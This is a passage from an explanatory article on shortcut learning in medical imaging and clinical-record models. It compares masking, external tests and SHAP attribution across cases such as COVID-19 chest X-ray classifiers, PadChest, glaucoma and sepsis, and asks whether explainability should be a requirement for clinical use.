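In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained AlexNet to separate COVID-19 films from two of the other collections, then tested it on held-out COVID-19 films and the collection it had not seen. The AUC was 0.68 with NIH as the unseen collection, 0.62 with CheXpert, and between 0.36 and 0.42 with Kaggle. The network labelled nearly every film COVID-19. It had apparently learned what its two negative collections looked like and treated anything else as COVID-19. Kaggle's films, which were of children, differed most from those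 collections, so they usually scored higher than the real COVID-19 films. An external AUC can therefore depend on how closely the new negatives resemble the old ones, as well as on whether the model recognises the disease.

Some of these problems were visible in the descriptions of the data. Maguolo and Nanni mention a study by Narin and colleagues that combined 50 COVID-19 films from the repository with 50 healthy films from Kaggle and reported 98% accuracy. Since the Kaggle films show children, the network could have scored well by estimating age. Castiglioni and colleagues trained on 250 positive and 250 healthy films they had collected themselves and reached an AUC of 0.80. Maguolo and Nanni consider that result free of the source problem.

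They proposed that every study using the COVID-19 repository also report how well a network recognises the source of its films. They call their figures a minimum because the black square hides clues to the source along with the lungs.

They trained AlexNet on the blacked-out films, so their experiment shows that clues to the source were available but not that the published COVID-19 classifiers relied on them. The Washington team used networks trained on whole films, and its heat maps and edited films showed that those networks responded to particular markers and to the position of the shoulders. By the spring of 2020, a careful reader had good reason to distrust the published scores and knew the likely cause. Attribution helped identify the specific cues and choose which to edit.

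*Mask of Truth* cites a later experiment in which ordinary COVID-19 classifiers could still separate healthy from unhealthy films even after the lungs were removed from the images, especially when the networks had not first trained on a related task. Such a test needs a control that covers a random area of the same size, to show how much of any drop in performance comes from losing part of the picture.

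Changing how images are prepared can also expose a shortcut. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* compares networks trained on brain scans prepared in different ways. Removing the skull improved performance, and the paper argues that this step steers a network towards features such as brain volume. Whether this counts as a shortcut is debatable, since brain shrinkage is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease. The study also examined heat maps, but a heat map of a single network would probably have highlighted the edge of the brain and looked sensible. Comparing the networks showed that how the developers prepared the scans had influenced what the network learned.

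### Masking and SHAP on the same networks

*Mask of Truth*, published in May 2025 by a team mostly at the IT University of Copenhagen, offers the best comparison because it used masking, a metadata baseline, an external test and SHAP to study networks trained for the same task. The team trained networks on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and pleural effusion. It prepared five versions of each X-ray: the whole image, the image without the lungs, the image without a rectangle around the lungs, only the lungs, and only the rectangle. It trained networks on each version and tested them on all five.

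The networks trained on whole films gave a surprising result. *Mask of Truth* reports these AUCs for effusion:

| Test films | AUC, networks trained on whole films |
|---|---|
| Lungs removed along their outline | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, cut out along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only a rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

The networks still detected effusion well with the lungs removed, but did no better than chance with only the lungs visible. For all five conditions, networks trained on whole films did better when the lungs were removed than when only the lungs were visible.

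The team also trained a logistic regression on birth year, sex and beam direction from the records to estimate how much a network could gain from patient traits alone. Its AUC was 0.72 for effusion, 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.77 for cardiomegaly. Networks trained and tested on films without the lung rectangle reached AUCs of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. Traits that a network might read from the neck, shoulders or abdomen therefore don't seem to explain all of its performance, though a logistic regression on three variables may not capture all the predictive information in them.

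Part of this result has possible explanations other than shortcuts. An effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, so a mask that follows the lung may leave the fluid visible in the "lungless" film and cut it out of the "lungs only" film. The rectangle removes most of this problem but not all, because its size depends on the size of the lungs, which disease can change. Lungs are also dark on an X-ray, so painting them black alters the film less than painting everything else black. The 0.47 may partly reflect how much the cut-out lungs differed from the films the network had trained on. Networks trained on the cut-out lungs reached at least 0.85 on them, so the lungs contained useful information.

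The study's human control helps with these objections. A radiology resident with five years of experience read 75 films, covering every condition and every kind of mask. In the films without lungs, the resident found two of the 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. A doctor could rarely see whatever the networks used in these films. However, the control had only one reader, who also found some of the whole films difficult.

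The networks did much worse on outside data. Those trained on whole PadChest films had an AUC of 0.72 for effusion and 0.62 for pneumonia on 22,004 films from ChestX-ray14. Networks trained only on the cut-out lungs scored even lower, at 0.53 and 0.55. But the team tested every network on complete films, which the lung-only networks had never seen, so the experiment is not a fair test of whether masking fixes the problem.

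Masking had shown that the networks used something outside the lungs, but not what it was. On films labelled as cardiomegaly, SHAP maps highlighted the pacemaker as well as the heart. The team notes that pacemakers and enlarged hearts can occur together without one causing the other. It did not report covering the pacemakers and running the networks again, so how much the pacemakers affected the predictions is unknown.

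On films without the lungs, SHAP also highlighted areas at the edge of the image, far from the heart, for no reason the team could find. One possible cause is the black padding the team added to films that were not square. The width of the padding reflects the film's original shape, which may differ between machines. Maguolo and Nanni had worried about the same clue. Grouping the films by padding width and comparing disease rates would test this idea without a network or an explanation. The team distinguishes shortcuts that make medical sense once someone sees them, such as a pacemaker, from less obvious ones, such as scanner noise, that SHAP may miss altogether.

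The glaucoma networks showed the opposite pattern. The team trained and tested them on separate parts of a collection of 1,345 eye photographs taken with three cameras.

| Trained and tested on | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 0.68 |
| Only the optic disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Photographs without the disc | 0.58 |
| Photographs without the rectangle | 0.44 |

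For these networks the optic disc matters most, as an ophthalmologist would expect, and only the test with enlarged windows showed that they use its size. SHAP highlighted the disc and also the edges of the eye, where one camera prints text and another crops the picture. The networks could do little without the disc, so the camera clues probably contributed little to the score. A table of glaucoma rates by camera would show whether those clues could have helped at all.

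A third way of looking inside the networks was misleading. The team compared the internal features (embeddings) that a network computed from whole and masked images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For chest films, whole images were more similar to those without lungs (0.90) than to those with only the lungs (0.76), as would be expected if the networks relied on the shortcut. The eye photographs showed the same pattern more strongly (0.97 without the disc and 0.69 with only the disc), although the glaucoma networks depended on the disc. A photograph without its disc shares most of its pixels with the original, so its features are similar whatever the network relies on.

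### Two cues that can replace each other

Removing one input at a time can miss inputs that a network uses, a weakness that Shapley values avoid. Suppose a text marker and a bright border are both typical of one hospital, and a network gives a film an output of 10 if either is present and 0 if both are missing. An auditor who covers the marker, restores it, and then covers the border gets an output of 10 both times, because the other feature is still visible. She would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

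Shapley values add the cues in both orders:

| Order | Marker adds | Border adds |
|---|---|---|
| Marker first, then border | 10 | 0 |
| Border first, then marker | 0 | 10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 5 | 5 |

Both cues get a clear score, and Expected Gradients can find them too. Suppose the output is the smaller of 10 and 10m + 10b, where m and b run from 0 to 1 as the marker and border fade in. On the finished film, the gradient for each cue is zero because the output is already at its maximum. But as the cues fade in together from a reference with neither, each gradient is 10 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second, so each cue averages 5.

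Real models have cues like these. Removing either antibiotics or the SOFA score from the sepsis model lowered its AUC by about 0.04, while removing both along with pneumonia lowered it by 0.13.

However, an auditor can cover everything outside the lungs, which removes the marker and the border together. The output then falls to 0, so one run shows that the network depends on something outside the lungs. To separate the two cues, she can uncover them one at a time, and the output is 10 with either one alone. For a film of 50 patches, it takes 100 runs to test each patch by removing only that patch and by keeping only that patch. Apart from the full and empty films, these are the combinations to which Kernel SHAP gives the most weight.

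Shapley values still have a small advantage, in principle, over testing cues one at a time. Suppose a model uses five cues and any three are enough for an output of 10. Removing one changes nothing, because four remain, and keeping only one gives 0. Neither test finds the cues, but each cue has a Shapley value of 2. If all five lie outside the lungs, covering everything outside the lungs would also reveal that the model relies on them.

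The advantage shrinks as the number of interchangeable cues grows, because the credit is divided among them. On the NIH films, about 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify the hospital almost with certainty. If a pneumonia network could use any one of 36 squares to add 10 to its output, each would get a Shapley value of 0.28. A lung opacity that independently added 2 would look seven times as important as any of them. The map would suggest that the network relies mainly on the lungs, but masking all 36 squares would remove five sixths of the output.

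Masking depends on knowing where the disease can appear. That is a reasonable assumption for pneumonia but less so for glaucoma, and masking can't separate a cue from the disease when the two overlap. *Mask of Truth* cites work by Hemelings and colleagues in which networks still detected glaucoma well with the optic disc hidden. Masking alone can't show whether those networks used a shortcut or real damage elsewhere in the eye.

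Patient records do not have an "outside" to mask, and in the hypertension model the SHAP ranking gave the clinician somewhere to look.

### Ten cases compared

The table shows how researchers found and tested the shortcuts in ten documented medical cases. It excludes cues that researchers planted, because SHAP's scores on those show what it can detect rather than what researchers have discovered with it.

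| Case | What first raised suspicion | What located the cue | What confirmed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and hospital identity, Zech and colleagues | External tests, scores for each hospital | Activation maps, looking at films | Cohorts with adjusted disease rates | Nothing in the models; a call for external tests |
| Sources of COVID-19 films, Maguolo and Nanni | All positives came from one collection | Only "outside the central square" | Recognition of the source without lungs | A proposed baseline test |
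| COVID-19 classifiers, DeGrave and colleagues | Near-perfect scores, then a drop on outside data | Expected Gradients maps, average images | Swapped markers, moved shoulders | Advice on collecting data |
| Chest films from PadChest, *Mask of Truth* | Masked lungs | SHAP, for pacemakers | No separate test of pacemakers | Nothing |
| Glaucoma and disc size, *Mask of Truth* | Knowledge that size alone is not a sign | Masks of different sizes | The same masks | Nothing |
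| Dark corners on melanoma images, Young and colleagues | Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM maps | The same maps | No test | Nothing |
| Hypertension drugs, Grout and colleagues | A clinician's reading of SHAP rankings | SHAP rankings | Inspection of the records | Patients removed, model retrained |
| Ovarian cancer outcomes | Feature selection and explainability analysis | The same analysis | Reading what the variables meant | Eight variables removed |
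| Children's respiratory notes, Shetty and colleagues | SHAP on a preliminary model | SHAP | Reading the notes | Text field removed |
| Antibiotics and sepsis, Xia and Yang | SHAP rankings and medical knowledge | SHAP rankings | Retraining without the variables | Nothing; the web tool still uses them |

Attribution raised the first suspicion in only one of the six imaging cases, the one involving dark corners, and nobody tested that suspicion by covering the corners. It was more useful for locating a cue after something else had shown that the model was faulty. In the COVID-19 audit, it led to an experiment that confirmed the cue, so that case remains the best evidence that heat maps help.

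In all four cases based on records, a ranking of the variables contributed to the first suspicion, and in three the team changed the data or the variables. The difference from the X-ray cases probably has more to do with the data than with the quality of the explanations. Deleting a column is easy, whereas removing the hospital's identity from an X-ray would mean altering most of the film, and a better collection of films may not exist.

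The table contains only shortcuts that researchers found and chose to publish, so it can't show how often a developer computed SHAP values, saw nothing odd and released a faulty model. It also depends on each paper's account of what came first, and such accounts tend to be neater than the actual events. None of the studies behind it compared auditors given attributions with auditors given masks and outside data to see which group found more shortcuts.

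### Whether explanation should be a condition of use

DeGrave and colleagues think explainable AI should be required before hospitals use such models, mainly because a model can pass an external test while relying on a cue found at every hospital. Attribution also needs no films from other hospitals, which are often slow to share them, and a developer can run it as soon as training ends.

The opposing view is that masking, better data and external tests are enough. No team discussed here argues exactly that, but Zech and colleagues come close. They argue that fully external testing, ideally on films from many hospitals, can reveal the biases of a single collection. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free set of statistical and AI tools for checking data before training. The tools give developers an overview of a collection and suggest which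 films a person should review. The paper names patient positioning and text annotations as typical shortcuts, and both are among the cues in the COVID-19 audit.

The chest drain is a good test of these positions. A pneumothorax network that relies on drains would pass an external test at a hospital where most pneumothorax patients already have one. Masking the area outside the lungs would not expose the shortcut, because the drain lies over the lungs. A data audit might record the drains only if someone had labelled them. SHAP maps could reveal what these checks had missed, because they could highlight a tube on film after film, and a radiologist who looked at them would recognise it.

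Zech and colleagues want developers to test a model prospectively, in the setting where doctors will use it. In this example, a trial in an emergency department would expose the network's failure on patients without drains. Such a trial is more demanding than an external test on stored films, and it also catches faults that no map would show, such as reliance on exposure or scanner noise. But it is expensive and comes late, and a heat map might have shown the network's reliance on drains months earlier.

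A requirement to explain a model would also need a standard for passing. The PadChest maps highlighted the heart, the pacemaker and some unexplained edges, and nobody has said how much emphasis on the pacemaker or the edges a regulator should accept. If the rule only required maps, a developer could comply with maps of a model that relies on exposure, which would show bright lungs on a faint haze. A rule that required the score on films without lungs, and the score from age, sex and beam direction alone, would at least give reviewers numbers to compare with the model's own. Those numbers can't show that a model is free of shortcuts either. *Mask of Truth* presents its masking as a way to evaluate the risk of shortcut learning, and further analysis is needed to establish whether a shortcut is present.

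The more useful rule would therefore require testing a model on the intended patients and treat attribution as one way to look for faults before that test. The case for requiring a ranking of variables is stronger for models built on patient records, where no mask can separate legitimate inputs from the rest, because the ranking takes little effort to produce and has led to corrections.

Most developers seem to do none of this. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed research on shortcuts published between 2010 and 2024, screening 173 papers and analysing 37 in detail. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' reactions. The team sorted methods for detecting shortcuts into those that examine the model, those that examine the data, and those based on uncertainty and bias.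 Attribution belongs to the first group and average images to the second.

The 37 papers are studies of shortcut learning, so they don't indicate how often ordinary developers check for it. Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues conclude that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. A developer who has run no checks would learn something from ablation, external tests, data audits or attribution, and the easiest first step is to list where the positive and negative cases came from.
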